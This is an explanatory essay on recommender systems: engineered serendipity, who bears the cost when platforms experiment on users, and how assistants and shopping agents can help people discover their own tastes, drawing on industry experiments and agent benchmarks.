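- It is refreshing, because it is new to her, unlike her usual choices or something she once liked and had forgotten.
- It is enriching. It might make her curious, move her or be useful, and it doesn't also harm or discourage her.

One man bought moccasin-style shoes that he would never otherwise have considered, and gradually came to like the style. Binst and colleagues call this taste-broadening serendipity. Another man already liked new wave music when Spotify played him a band from Belarus. He and his friends got further into the genre and now go to a festival in The Hague every year. This is taste-deepening serendipity, and a formula that rewards distance from a person's past choices would give the recommendation a low score.

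All three qualities have to be present. Binst and colleagues therefore object to metrics that add them up, because a very high score on one can hide a very low score on another. They suggest setting a minimum score for each instead.

The interviews can't show how common such finds are. Binst and colleagues asked for good examples, yet many people struggled to remember a recommendation that had improved their lives. Some remembered recommendations that had made their lives worse. One man liked a few posts during a sad period, and within a day or two Instagram had filled his page with depressing ones.

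### Google's early experiment

The main early evidence from industry is *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Google. They worked on a recommender that chose from 10 million items on a platform with billions of users. It learned from rewards, which it received when people responded well to a recommendation. The researchers tried three changes:

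- Spreading. Training pushed the system to spread its recommendations over more items, whether or not they suited the user.
- A bonus for new interests. If a user enjoyed something from a topic she hadn't touched in the past week, the system multiplied its reward, by four in the live test. An unfamiliar item that she ignored still earned nothing.
- A flag. The system marked these successful surprises in her history, so that it could take more account of them when choosing what to show next.

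The researchers first tested the changes on past data. They defined serendipity as the share of recommendations that people responded well to and that came from a topic they hadn't encountered in the past year.

| Version | Accuracy | Diversity of topics | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Mild spreading | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 |
| Strong spreading | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
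| Bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Bonus and flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

The bonus lowered accuracy by 10% and raised serendipity by 19%, or by 24% with the flag. In live tests, the bonus improved the platform's main measure of enjoyment, but spreading made no significant difference to it. Lower accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because mild spreading lowered accuracy about as much as the bonus did. This supports the researchers' view that people benefit from surprises that suit them rather than from variety itself.

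People whose system had the bonus also engaged with more topics each week than the comparison group, and the gap grew over six weeks. Adding the flag brought people back on more days. It also led more "casual" users, who visit on one to four days a fortnight, to become much more active "core" users. The researchers treat this conversion as a sign of better long-term experience, but they tested the flag for only two weeks.

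### Do people like being surprised?

For *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) surveyed users of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Each person answered questions about one product picked by one of four randomly assigned algorithms. Among the 2,348 people in the analysis, those who called the product "a pleasant surprise" tended to be more satisfied with it. The estimated effect was 0.30 standard deviations, slightly larger than for relevance or good timing and much larger than for novelty (0.07).

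The researchers call these relationships causal, but people answered both questions at the same time, and calling a product a pleasant surprise is almost the same as saying you are satisfied with it.

The comparison of algorithms is better evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. The algorithm designed for serendipity satisfied people most. But people also found its suggestions the most relevant and the best timed, and no more unexpected than those of an algorithm designed for relevance, so they may have liked it simply because its suggestions were good. An algorithm that showed everyone the most popular products made the suggestions that people found most unexpected and least satisfying.

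Li Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 475 people about film recommendations. Serendipitous films broadened people's preferences under most definitions of serendipity, but they didn't make people more satisfied under any of them. A recommender could therefore help someone discover new tastes without scoring better on satisfaction.

### Language models that propose new interests

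A recommender trained on users' activity on a platform mainly learns which interests already go together there. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) points out that this is true even of systems designed to explore new interests. A language model can draw on what it has learned outside the platform. In Google's first version of this approach, the language model used two of a user's past interests to propose a new one, and an ordinary recommender then picked videos within it.

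The next problem was making the proposals suit people. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained the model directly on users' reactions. It soon learned that words such as "cat" and "BTS" earned high rewards, and kept proposing them. The team then used two models. One generates five times as many new interests as the system needs, and the other keeps the 20% that users with similar histories seem most likely to enjoy. In a live test, this increased both viewing and the range of interests people explored, though novelty fell slightly.

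Yong and colleagues built a similar system for Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. It infers the need behind a user's searches, then suggests other products that might meet it. For example, someone who searches for running shoes may want to get fit, and so might like a yoga mat. The share of clicks that went to new kinds of products rose by 4.85%, and viewing time rose by 0.15%. But the share of new kinds of products on display rose by 4.62%, so people probably clicked on more of them mainly because they saw more.

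The newest large test is *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Google. Their model summarizes what a user already watches and suggests related topics that would be new to her. After more than 30 days, the results compared with the usual system were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.04% |
| Active users | +0.03% |
| Topics people engaged with | +0.04% |
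| Users with several lasting topics | +0.03% |

Watch time increased by about a second and a half per hour. The number of people with several lasting topics rose by three for every 10,000 who would have had them anyway. These effects are small, but on a platform with billions of users they add up to many people. A few people could also have benefited a lot, which an average wouldn't show. The gains can't all be credited to the new topics, because the comparison group had no summaries of their existing interests.

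The system showed videos from the new topics 41% less often than videos from the summaries, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model finds interests the usual system misses. Another explanation is that a later ranking stage, which selects the videos people see, let through only the unfamiliar videos they were most likely to watch.

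### The case against engineered surprise

Supporters can point to the growing range of topics in the 2021 experiment and the lasting topics in the 2026 one. Surprising recommendations seem to widen what people watch, for at least a few weeks.

One objection is that engineered surprise is still prediction, because the app surprises the newcomer only with things it predicts she will like. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a serendipitous video as one from a different narrow topic within the same broad topic. A system like this could lead her from pottery to basket weaving if both count as crafts, but not to salsa.

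A supporter could reply that a friend who lends a reader an unlikely book is also predicting what she will like, and the book can still surprise her. That seems right about her enjoyment. But if the app only offers surprises it predicts she will find relevant, it never tests its predictions of what she would dislike, unless it also makes a few random suggestions.

Another objection is that the metrics don't measure what people experience. Kang and colleagues compared four standard serendipity formulas with serendipity ratings from more than 11,000 shoppers and nearly 500 film viewers. The highest correlation between a formula's scores and people's ratings was 0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. The best combination of language models reached about 0.2. A company could therefore raise its serendipity score a great deal without its users noticing any difference.

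*A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Tokutake, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) found that no recommender designed for serendipity consistently beat the others, and that an ordinary one sometimes did better. But a language model judged the results. When asked to sort films into serendipitous, neutral and not serendipitous, it agreed with viewers only 47% of the time, while always answering "not serendipitous" would have been right about 62% of the time.

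Platforms also have a commercial reason to surprise users. Yong and colleagues list lower user retention and revenue among the effects of boring people. Haoting Wang's team at Google reports that its 2025 system improved users' satisfaction, but one of the two measures it used for satisfaction is the number of people who spend more than ten minutes a day on the platform.

### Whether staying longer means discovering something

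Suppose the app shows the newcomer a salsa video. She might watch salsa videos for forty minutes every night and never dance, or she might join a class, love it and open the app half as often. A platform that measures retention would count the first outcome as a success and the second as a failure, even though she finds out whether she likes dancing only in the second.

People may watch more because they have discovered new interests, but also because of habit, better entertainment or trouble stopping. The number of topics someone returns to is a better sign of discovery than viewing time, because it at least shows that her interests have spread. But it doesn't show whether those interests would last without the app's recommendations. A platform could test this by no longer recommending a topic and seeing whether she searches for it herself.

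Better evidence would come from what people do elsewhere. The man who goes to the festival every year clearly found something he values, as did a woman in the same interviews who became a vegetarian after Netflix recommended a documentary about twins. To learn whether recommendations cause many such changes, researchers would need to show surprising recommendations to a randomly chosen group, then ask everyone in the study months later what they had taken up. If 90 in 1,000 people who got the surprising recommendations were still pursuing a new interest, compared with 60 in 1,000 who didn't get them, the recommendations would probably account for about 30 of the 90. None of the live tests described here measured this.

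### Adding surprise to an assistant

Someone designing an assistant for the newcomer could go about it like this:

1. Choose the kind of surprise. If she wants to get more out of pottery, the assistant should look for a kiln-building weekend or a potter she hasn't heard of. If she is tired of crafts, it should look further away. It could also bring back something she used to enjoy.
2. Set a budget. Suppose she likes half of the familiar suggestions and a tenth of the unfamiliar ones. Giving one of ten weekly places to a surprise for 20 weeks costs her ten suggestions she would have liked and brings her two. That is worthwhile only if one of the two is likely to become a lasting interest. She should be able to change the budget, and a curious person may want a larger one.
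3. Protect those places. If the usual ranking can overrule the surprises, most of them may never reach her. The assistant should also suggest a new topic more than once, since she may have been busy the first time, and keep an occasional place for something it doesn't expect her to like.
4. Ask her about the results. Shortly after she tries something, the assistant can ask whether she would have found it herself, whether it made a change and whether it added anything to her week. It should count the suggestion as serendipitous only if she gives a reasonably high answer to all three.
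5. Check again after three months. The assistant can ask what she still does, including away from the app. If she has dropped everything it suggested, it should try a different kind of surprise or fewer of them, even if she clicked on them all.

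## Who pays when a recommender system experiments

Recommender systems depend on people trying things, so somebody has to be the first to try a new class. If an app sends the newcomer, she may have a bad evening, and most of what the app learns from her visit will help other people.

Suppose ten tourists each have one evening in a small town. They all have the same tastes, and dinner at the usual restaurant is worth 6 points to each. A new restaurant has a 40% chance of being worth 9 points and a 60% chance of being worth 3, and one visit shows which. One tourist goes there, and the other nine hear how it was before they choose.

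| | New restaurant is good (40%) | New restaurant is bad (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist who goes first | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Each of the other nine | 9 | 6 | 7.2 |

The tourist who goes first gives up 0.6 points on average, and each of the others gains 1.2. Together the ten get 70.2 points instead of the 60 they would get at the usual restaurant. But a tourist who thinks only of her own evening won't go first, so all ten may end up at the usual place.

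Someone who lived in the town would have her own reason to try the new restaurant, as in the salsa example. Just one later visit would be worth 1.2 points more to her on average, twice what she gave up. So the conflict is greatest for things people do only once or twice, such as booking a holiday hotel.

Publishing every review doesn't guarantee that anyone will try an option that could turn out to be better. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) models people who choose between two options after seeing all earlier results. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the chance that nobody ever tries the less promising option is at least the difference between the two expected values. With expected values of 0.6 and 0.5, that chance is at least one in ten.

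### Recommending what nobody has tested

Economists have studied how a platform could get people to test such options when it can't pay or order them to. The approach in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) relies on the platform seeing everyone's results while individual users don't.

In their example, applied to restaurants, restaurant A is worth between −1 and 5 points and restaurant B between −5 and 5, with every value equally likely. A is worth 2 points on average and B 0, so the first diner goes to A. If the platform publishes her score, the second diner tries B only if A scored below 0, which happens one time in six; otherwise nobody ever tries B.

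Now suppose the platform hides A's score and recommends B to the second diner whenever A scored 1 or less. She knows this rule. In these cases A scores 0 on average, the same as B, so she has no reason to refuse. She now tries B one time in three. If A scored between 0 and 1, she would probably have done better at A, but she can't tell when this is the case.

Later diners are easier to persuade, because a recommendation of B might mean that somebody has already tried it and found it better. The platform can therefore get B tested even when A scored quite well. Slivkins sums up a related method as "hide a little persuasion in a lot of exploitation". Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people the platform has to use as testers stays below a fixed limit, however many users it has, so with enough users the average loss per person becomes tiny.

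Some platforms already experiment on their users. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of Waze, a navigation company, admitted that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. The driver may sit in traffic, but Waze learns how fast the road is and can direct later drivers better.

In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (2018), Che and Hörner study a product that people learn about gradually. They call a recommendation "spam" if the platform doesn't yet have good evidence for it. An earlier version, *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), includes a simple example about films, which is easier to follow with invented numbers.

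Suppose 40 of 100 new films are good. A good film gives a viewer 1 point and a bad one takes 1 away, so she watches a film only if it has at least an even chance of being good. The platform's own research identifies 10 of the good films, which it recommends to everyone. It also recommends each of the other 90 to a third of its early users. An early user gets 40 recommendations. The 10 based on research are all good, and so are about 10 of the other 30. Half of her recommendations are good, so she is just willing to follow them.

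The more early users watch a good film, the more likely the platform is to find out that it is good. In this example, it can recommend 10 more good films to later users:

| Points per user over the 100 films | Only well-founded recommendations | With unfounded ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Early users | 10 | 0 |
| Later users | 10 | 20 |

The unfounded recommendations use up everything early users would have gained from the platform. They increase total enjoyment only if later users outnumber early ones.

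In the full model, the platform does best to spam very little just after a release, when users would doubt that it could know much, then to spam more often, and to stop if the product starts to look bad. If people can wait for others to go first, the platform does best to give no recommendations for a while and then send many at once. *Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform* finds that suspending recommendations for a time after bad early feedback can also make sense.

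Che and Hörner give a reasonable defence of such experiments. A platform offers many films released at different times, so a user who tests one film benefits from other people's tests of the rest. This argument works for someone who watches films every week but not for a tourist who uses a restaurant app once.

### Using people without telling them

Users in these models know the platform's general policy but not which recommendations are tests. Real users often know neither, so a platform that experiments in secret can't claim that its users would have agreed. The models also assume that the platform keeps its promise not to experiment too much. Slivkins points out that people may dislike being singled out for exploration, or refuse to follow a recommendation that comes without evidence.

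In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) warn that users could see recommendations made as experiments as "a betrayal of trust". They propose a guarantee that, given everything the platform knows, its recommendation to each user is expected to be at least as good for her as what she would have chosen alone.

In their example, three options are expected to be worth 15, 10 and 5 points. The first user picks the most promising one, and it turns out to be worth only 8. The platform can then send the next user to the option expected to be worth 10, or choose randomly between that option and the one expected to be worth 5. The chance of the 5-point option can be at most 40%, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. A stricter version of the guarantee would rule out the 5-point option. If the first option had been worth 12, the platform couldn't test the others at all.

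This guarantee protects users, but it would stop anyone from trying the new restaurant in the tourist example, since 5.4 is less than 6. The ten tourists would then miss out on 10.2 points between them.

A platform could instead show people real results and let them choose. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the platform shows each user the results of certain earlier users, whom it selects before knowing those results. Some early users see only results from their own small group. In some groups the popular option happens to do badly, so members try the other one. Later users see the combined results of many groups. Nobody gets an unfounded recommendation, although early users see less than the platform could have shown them. A March 2026 revision needs fewer assumptions about how people respond to the results.

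*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) also relaxes the assumptions of the early models, in which everyone starts with the same beliefs and nothing changes over time. Its users may disagree about the options, and the options may slowly change. Following the recommendations is still roughly in each user's interest if she doesn't know exactly where she is in the queue. She might know, for example, that she is about the 113,495th user, but only to within 500 places. The tourist example shows why this uncertainty helps. Someone who is equally likely to be in any of the ten places expects 7.02 points if one of them goes first, so she would want the platform to send somebody.

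The problem is harder when users have outside information, such as a traffic report on the radio or a friend's account of a restaurant. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) describes a case in which half the users privately know all the earlier results and the platform can't tell which half. Plain recommendations fail here, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. Other kinds of message can still work, though in some other cases nothing does.

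### Reserved slots for new videos

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2024) tested exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. Ordinary experiments can't measure how exploration affects the catalogue, because a video that one group of users discovers becomes available to the comparison group too. The team therefore divided the videos as well as the users.

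In the comparison group, the usual system filled every slot. In the other group, the platform reserved some slots for new or little-seen videos that resembled what each user had watched before. A video was no longer eligible for these slots after it received a set number of positive interactions, and the researchers counted only the positive interactions it received after that.

| Positive interactions a video had to reach | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos that reached it |
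|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The reserved slots more than doubled the number of videos that had some early success and increased the number that became very popular by about half. These videos had to succeed without further help, so the usual system had apparently been missing many that people would like. The gap in early successes also widened over time, because creators in the group with reserved slots made more videos that found an audience.

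Su and colleagues tested whether a larger catalogue matters to users by hiding a random share of the videos from some of them for four weeks. The number of people who used the platform each day and had a satisfying experience, as predicted from survey answers, fell significantly. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos with an audience.

This supports exploration only indirectly. Hiding videos at random also removes people's established favourites, so the loss may be larger than the gain from adding the same number of unknown videos. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could level off once the catalogue is large enough.

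Another of their experiments shows more directly how people benefit from other users' trials. Two groups got recommendations from a system that did no exploring, but the model used for the first group had learned from users who were exploring, and the model used for the second from users who weren't. The first group was more satisfied, and its lead grew over three months.

Su and colleagues note that exploration often reduces engagement at first, but their results don't show how this loss was spread among users. Exploration doesn't always leave users worse off. In a six-week test, the system gave videos with uncertain predictions an occasional chance to rank higher. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded well to 1.25% more topics.

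### Which users do the testing

When some people explore, others can wait for the results. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares someone who must try restaurants herself with someone who can see what other diners do. The first person's regret keeps growing, as it does for any bandit player on her own, but the free rider's regret never rises above a fixed limit.

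If everyone has the same taste, the free rider doesn't need to know how much the others enjoyed their meals, because she can see where a sensible diner keeps going back. If tastes differ, she needs to know the others' tastes and their ratings, and some mix of their tastes has to resemble her own. A person with very unusual taste has nobody to copy, so she presumably has to do more testing herself.

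Sharing a system with a larger group can also hurt a minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example loosely based on driving directions. With a standard algorithm, the minority's total regret stays below a fixed limit if the system serves only them. If it also serves the majority, the minority's regret grows with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users means twice the regret. In a slightly different example, the majority's presence helps the minority by just as much. The paper proves that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two results.

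The harm almost disappears if users and options vary enough. The system can then recommend whatever looks best to each person and still learn about all the options, because different people get different recommendations. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the harmful example "somewhat pathological" because it depends on a fixed number of rounds and the harm goes away in the very long run. But a minority may suffer real losses before then.

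Baek and Farias study how to divide the testing between groups of users. Suppose a new café is worth 5 points per visit, but nobody knows this yet. Vegetarians have a usual place worth 6 points, and everyone else has one worth 7, so a vegetarian loses 1 point on each test visit and anyone else loses 2. Vegetarians also need more visits to be sure the café is worse than their usual place, because the difference is smaller. By a standard rule, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many visits, so suppose vegetarians need 16 and the others need 4.

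| Who tests the café | Vegetarians lose | Others lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group tests it separately | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Vegetarians make all 16 visits for both groups | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Vegetarians make 14 visits and the others make 2 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

An algorithm that minimizes total regret sends only the vegetarians to test the café. They gain nothing from sharing what they learn, while the others no longer have to test it. Baek and Farias prove that this happens quite generally. The system has people with poor alternatives do the testing because they have less to lose.

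Their solution comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It picks the division that maximizes

(what group A saves) × (what group B saves)

where each group's saving is measured against testing alone. If either group saves nothing, the product is zero. In the café example, the best division saves the vegetarians 2 points and the others 4, and raises the total loss from 16 to 18. Baek and Farias also tried the method on real data about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can vary tenfold between patients. It spread the savings more evenly across race and age groups, and total regret rose only slightly.

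### Sharing the cost more fairly

The simplest change is to label the tests. An app could tell the tourists that nobody has rated the new restaurant yet. They would then know what they were agreeing to, but all ten would refuse if they cared only about the food. In the film example, viewers who could pick out the unfounded recommendations would ignore them all. Labelling therefore works only if some people have another reason to try something untested.

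Some people enjoy being first. A tourist who values novelty at more than 0.6 points loses nothing by going. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), using film and music data, found that pushing novelty equally on everyone can harm some users more than others. This supports sending more tests to people who like them. An app could also ask for consent in advance, for example by letting users choose how many untested options they want each month.

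Volunteers may not be typical, though. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) warns that relying on them can bias what a platform learns. If only people who love spicy food try the new restaurant, they might rate it 9 when most people would rate it 4. The platform can reduce this bias by inviting some less adventurous people and comparing their ratings.

Payment could attract a wider range of people. If each of the nine other tourists gave up the equivalent of 0.18 points to compensate the one who went first, all ten would average 7.02. Kremer and colleagues find that a platform with a limited budget should spend it all on the second user in line, because an early test helps everyone who comes after. But Che and Hörner point out that platforms rarely pay for experiments, since they can't easily check whether a reviewer tried something and gave an honest opinion. One exception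 is Amazon's Vine programme, which gives selected reviewers free products. Payment could also shift the testing onto people who are short of money.

Taking turns going first requires no money. If the same ten people ate in ten towns and each went first once, each would expect 70.2 points over the ten dinners instead of 60. But equal turns don't mean equal losses, because someone who can afford one dinner out a month loses more from a bad one than someone who eats out every night. A platform could run fewer tests on people who use it rarely or have more at stake.

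A restaurant app or video feed might sensibly combine these remedies by asking for consent, labeling the tests and limiting how many each person gets. It would pay people only when the likely harm is worse than a dull evening.

A personal assistant is a harder case because the newcomer expects it to act for her, not for its other users. Bahar and colleagues describe a stricter standard, based on the legal duty of a fiduciary such as a trustee, under which the system must always use everything it knows in the interest of the person it is serving. They point out that such a system rarely learns anything new but may be the only acceptable kind in banking or health care. If the assistant's maker wants to find out whether a new percussion class is any good, the assistant can still ask the newcomer whether she would like to be one of the first to try it, and tell her that her rating will help other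 people choose.

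## Designing tools that let people test their own tastes

An assistant that asks someone what she likes gets a useful answer only if she knows. In *Beyond expert users*, a Stanford paper from June 2026, Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin model shoppers who often don't. They start from Nelson's distinction between search and experience goods, add a third category that economists call credence, and apply all three to single features of a product:

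- Search features are ones a shopper can state when asked, such as her size or budget.
- Experience features are ones she can judge only when she sees examples, such as how high a boot should come up her ankle.
- Credence features mean nothing to her until someone explains them, such as whether a dress is made of viscose or lyocell.

A question brings out only search features. Examples also bring out experience features, and explanations also bring out credence features.

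Say the newcomer joins a walking club and needs boots. The best pair for her would be brown, size 39 and under £120, with a high ankle, a wide fit and deep lugs, which are the rubber studs on the sole. She starts out knowing only her size and budget. Five turns with a shopping agent might go like this:

| Turn | What the agent does | What she learns about her own wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which colour and lug depth she prefers | She wants brown. She has never heard of lugs. |
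| 2 | Shows her a low boot and a high one | She wants a high ankle. |
| 3 | Explains that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit dry paths | She wants deep lugs, because the club walks all winter. |
| 4 | Asks whether brown is essential | Nothing new |
| 5 | Shows another boot, but describes only its size, colour and price | Nothing new |

She now knows five of the six things that matter to her. The agent recommends five pairs, two of which differ only in width. Nobody has told her that boots come in different widths, so she has an even chance of buying the pair that pinches.

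### What real shoppers asked for

Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation.

Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for explanations. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of questions that people will find hard.

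The study is weaker evidence that the help worked, because any written answer counted as a preference and no group heard the question again without help. Some people who said they didn't care may have known too little to care. Nobody wore a sweater, so the study can't show whether people would have liked what they asked for.

### How AI agents did

CoShop, a later benchmark, simulates 300 shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. Each shopper's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. A language model writes the shopper's messages, but it can state a preference only after the agent has elicited it in the right way. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

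| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The stronger models had more trouble helping shoppers form preferences than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, but 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations first.

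The agents' instructions described the three situations and what to do in each, yet none of the agents regularly explained unfamiliar features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests for shoppers to confirm something they had already said. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a shopper asked for more detail about an item and got only information she already had. Claude Haiku 4.5 described nonexistent products in 47% of its conversations.

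GPT-4.1 mini, the oldest of the five models, had the best average. It typically used all five turns and showed the most examples, while GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and focused on searching. An agent that tries to save the shopper time can end up searching hard before either of them has worked out what the shopper wants.

Saracay and colleagues also tried two remedies. When they replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. But a real shopper, unlike a simulated one, probably wouldn't read a list of dozens of features to the end. The second remedy, giving the agent access to the shopper's past purchases or ratings, lowered the average to 24%.

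The scores may be slightly too low, because the software that interpreted the agents' questions missed some that a person would have understood. The models came out between April 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark released in August, shows a similar weakness in models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its shopping tasks, agents satisfied 71% to 84% of the firm preferences that simulated shoppers had but hadn't mentioned, but only 9% to 30% of the preferences that shoppers formed when an agent mentioned a feature, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes. The gap was smaller in travel planning. Telling the agents to consider, before each step, what they didn't know made no consistent difference.

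### What a fixed target leaves out

Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as something people construct, but the simulated shoppers in CoShop start with a target item. Each preference a shopper "forms" is a fact about that item, so an agent can uncover it or miss it but never change it. A real shopper who sees only expensive boots might come to want them, but CoShop can't detect an agent that steers people this way.

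*AcCoRD* has a related problem. Its shopper wants carbon-fibre plates as soon as the agent mentions them, and the agent scores points for providing them. A shop could use the same skill to sell her things she would have been happy without.

Treating what someone wants as fixed may be a fair approximation for short tasks. Kim and colleagues, who trained a model to help people work out what they want to write, reviewed the conversations from their 75-person study and found only four with a real change of mind. But participants spent only about 15 minutes on a story, poem or essay, and a taste for coffee or salsa takes longer to develop.

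"Experience" can also involve less here than it did for Nelson. A shopper can judge a V-neck from a picture. But a newcomer can't learn from a video of a salsa class how she will feel during one, so for tastes like this the tool has to get her to the class.

### Three interfaces for exploring

In the previous section's example, tourists would all have avoided a restaurant they knew was untested. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) describes an experiment in which film viewers reacted differently. The analysis covers 94 people, who each chose a film to watch on two versions of a website. One version mixed unlabelled random films into the recommendations, while the other put them in a separate panel labelled "Random movies".

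With the labelled panel, people opened, saved or chose random films an average of 1.71 times, compared with 0.97 times when the films were mixed in. They used the personalized recommendations about as much as before. They trusted the site slightly more and were slightly more satisfied with it, but they were no happier with the film they picked.

The panel changed the layout as well as adding a label, so the layout may explain part of the effect. The analysis also left out people who gave their chosen film a low rating, some of whom may have explored and regretted it. The result may not apply to choices such as restaurants, where a bad pick can spoil an evening, because looking at a random film takes only one click.

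People can also choose how varied their recommendations are. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users of MovieLens, the film site discussed earlier. Some users got a row of unusually varied recommendations, others got the row and a slider with five levels of variety, and the rest saw no change. The researchers grouped users by how varied their past ratings were and analysed each group separately.

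The new features seemed to suit people with narrow tastes better than people with varied tastes. Those with narrow tastes who had the slider logged in more often during the experiment than similar people without it (8.3 against 5.7 times a month). In the three months after the slider disappeared, they looked at more films per visit (2.4 against 1.7). People whose tastes were already varied saved fewer films to watch later when they had the slider (0.69 against 1.03 per visit).

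These differences are uncertain, because Sun and colleagues made many comparisons and most had no clear result. People moved the slider less than once each on average over the six weeks, so it can't have taught them much about their tastes. Survey answers suggested that they preferred getting the varied row to adjusting the variety themselves.

Oku (2026), in *RecField*, tested a tool that lets people explore films as a by-product of organising them. People arrange films on a large canvas and group them as they like. When someone groups several Studio Ghibli films, the tool offers lists of other films with labels such as "Director: Hayao Miyazaki" and "music: Joe Hisaishi". The labels could help them notice what their favourites have in common and which of those shared features they like.

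In an experiment, 57 people, half of them with these lists, spent about ten minutes organizing films and marking favourites, then rated up to five of the favourites. People with the lists agreed more strongly that a film had broadened their preferences (3.16 against 2.61 out of 5) and that they now wanted to watch it. They didn't find their favourites more unexpected.

Only 15 of the 108 favourites this group rated came straight from the lists, and the difference was about as large for the other 93. Oku suggests that the lists prompted people to search for themselves and to look again at films they already knew. The experiment can't confirm this, and its analysis treated several ratings by the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, counting accepted recommendations would have missed most of the apparent benefit.

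### A term of testing

These findings suggest a procedure for the newcomer's evening classes, though none of the studies tested all of its steps together.

The assistant starts by asking her to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much she will enjoy each of a few classes. If she can't, it should explain the class or show her a short clip before asking again. It doesn't share its own predictions yet.

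Next, it books a small number of contrasting trials. Some people in Kim and colleagues' study found the model's options "overwhelming", and some found them "a bit standardised", so a few very different classes are probably better than a dozen similar ones. The classes should also differ in ways that show what she is responding to. These four separate music from working with others:

| Class | Music | Working with others | Her forecast | Her rating |
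|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salsa | Yes | Yes | 40 | 75 |
| Guitar | Yes | No | 60 | 70 |
| Improvised theatre | No | Yes | 50 | 45 |
| Life drawing | No | No | 70 | 40 |

She rates each class the same evening, without seeing her forecast, and adds a few words about what she liked or disliked. Without those comments, her rating of the drawing class wouldn't show that she spent it worrying about her parking meter.

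The assistant then shows her the results. On average, she rated the classes with music 30 points higher than those without, although she had expected to like them 10 points less. Working with others changed her ratings by only 5 points. The assistant should present her apparent preference for music as a guess to test, because four evenings are little evidence and the guitar teacher may have been very good. A choir would be a good next trial. She could also try life drawing again, in case the first evening was unlucky. Classes that people take weeks to enjoy need a longer trial.

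After that, she needs time to settle. Kim and colleagues scored models out of 100 on how much they helped simulated users discover what they wanted. A model that usually kept revising a single draft scored about 35, and a version that mostly offered new options did no better. The best version alternated between the two and scored 45. For the newcomer, this might mean a month of salsa before the assistant suggests anything else.

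Finally, the assistant helps less each term. In the second term, she chooses which classes to compare, and the assistant just looks up their meeting times. In the third, it helps only when she asks.

### Telling whether it worked

The main test is whether she can predict without help how much she will enjoy new classes, as suggested earlier for people who hand their choices over. In the first term, her forecasts were off by an average of 20 points. At the end of the year, she could try again with four classes she has never been to.

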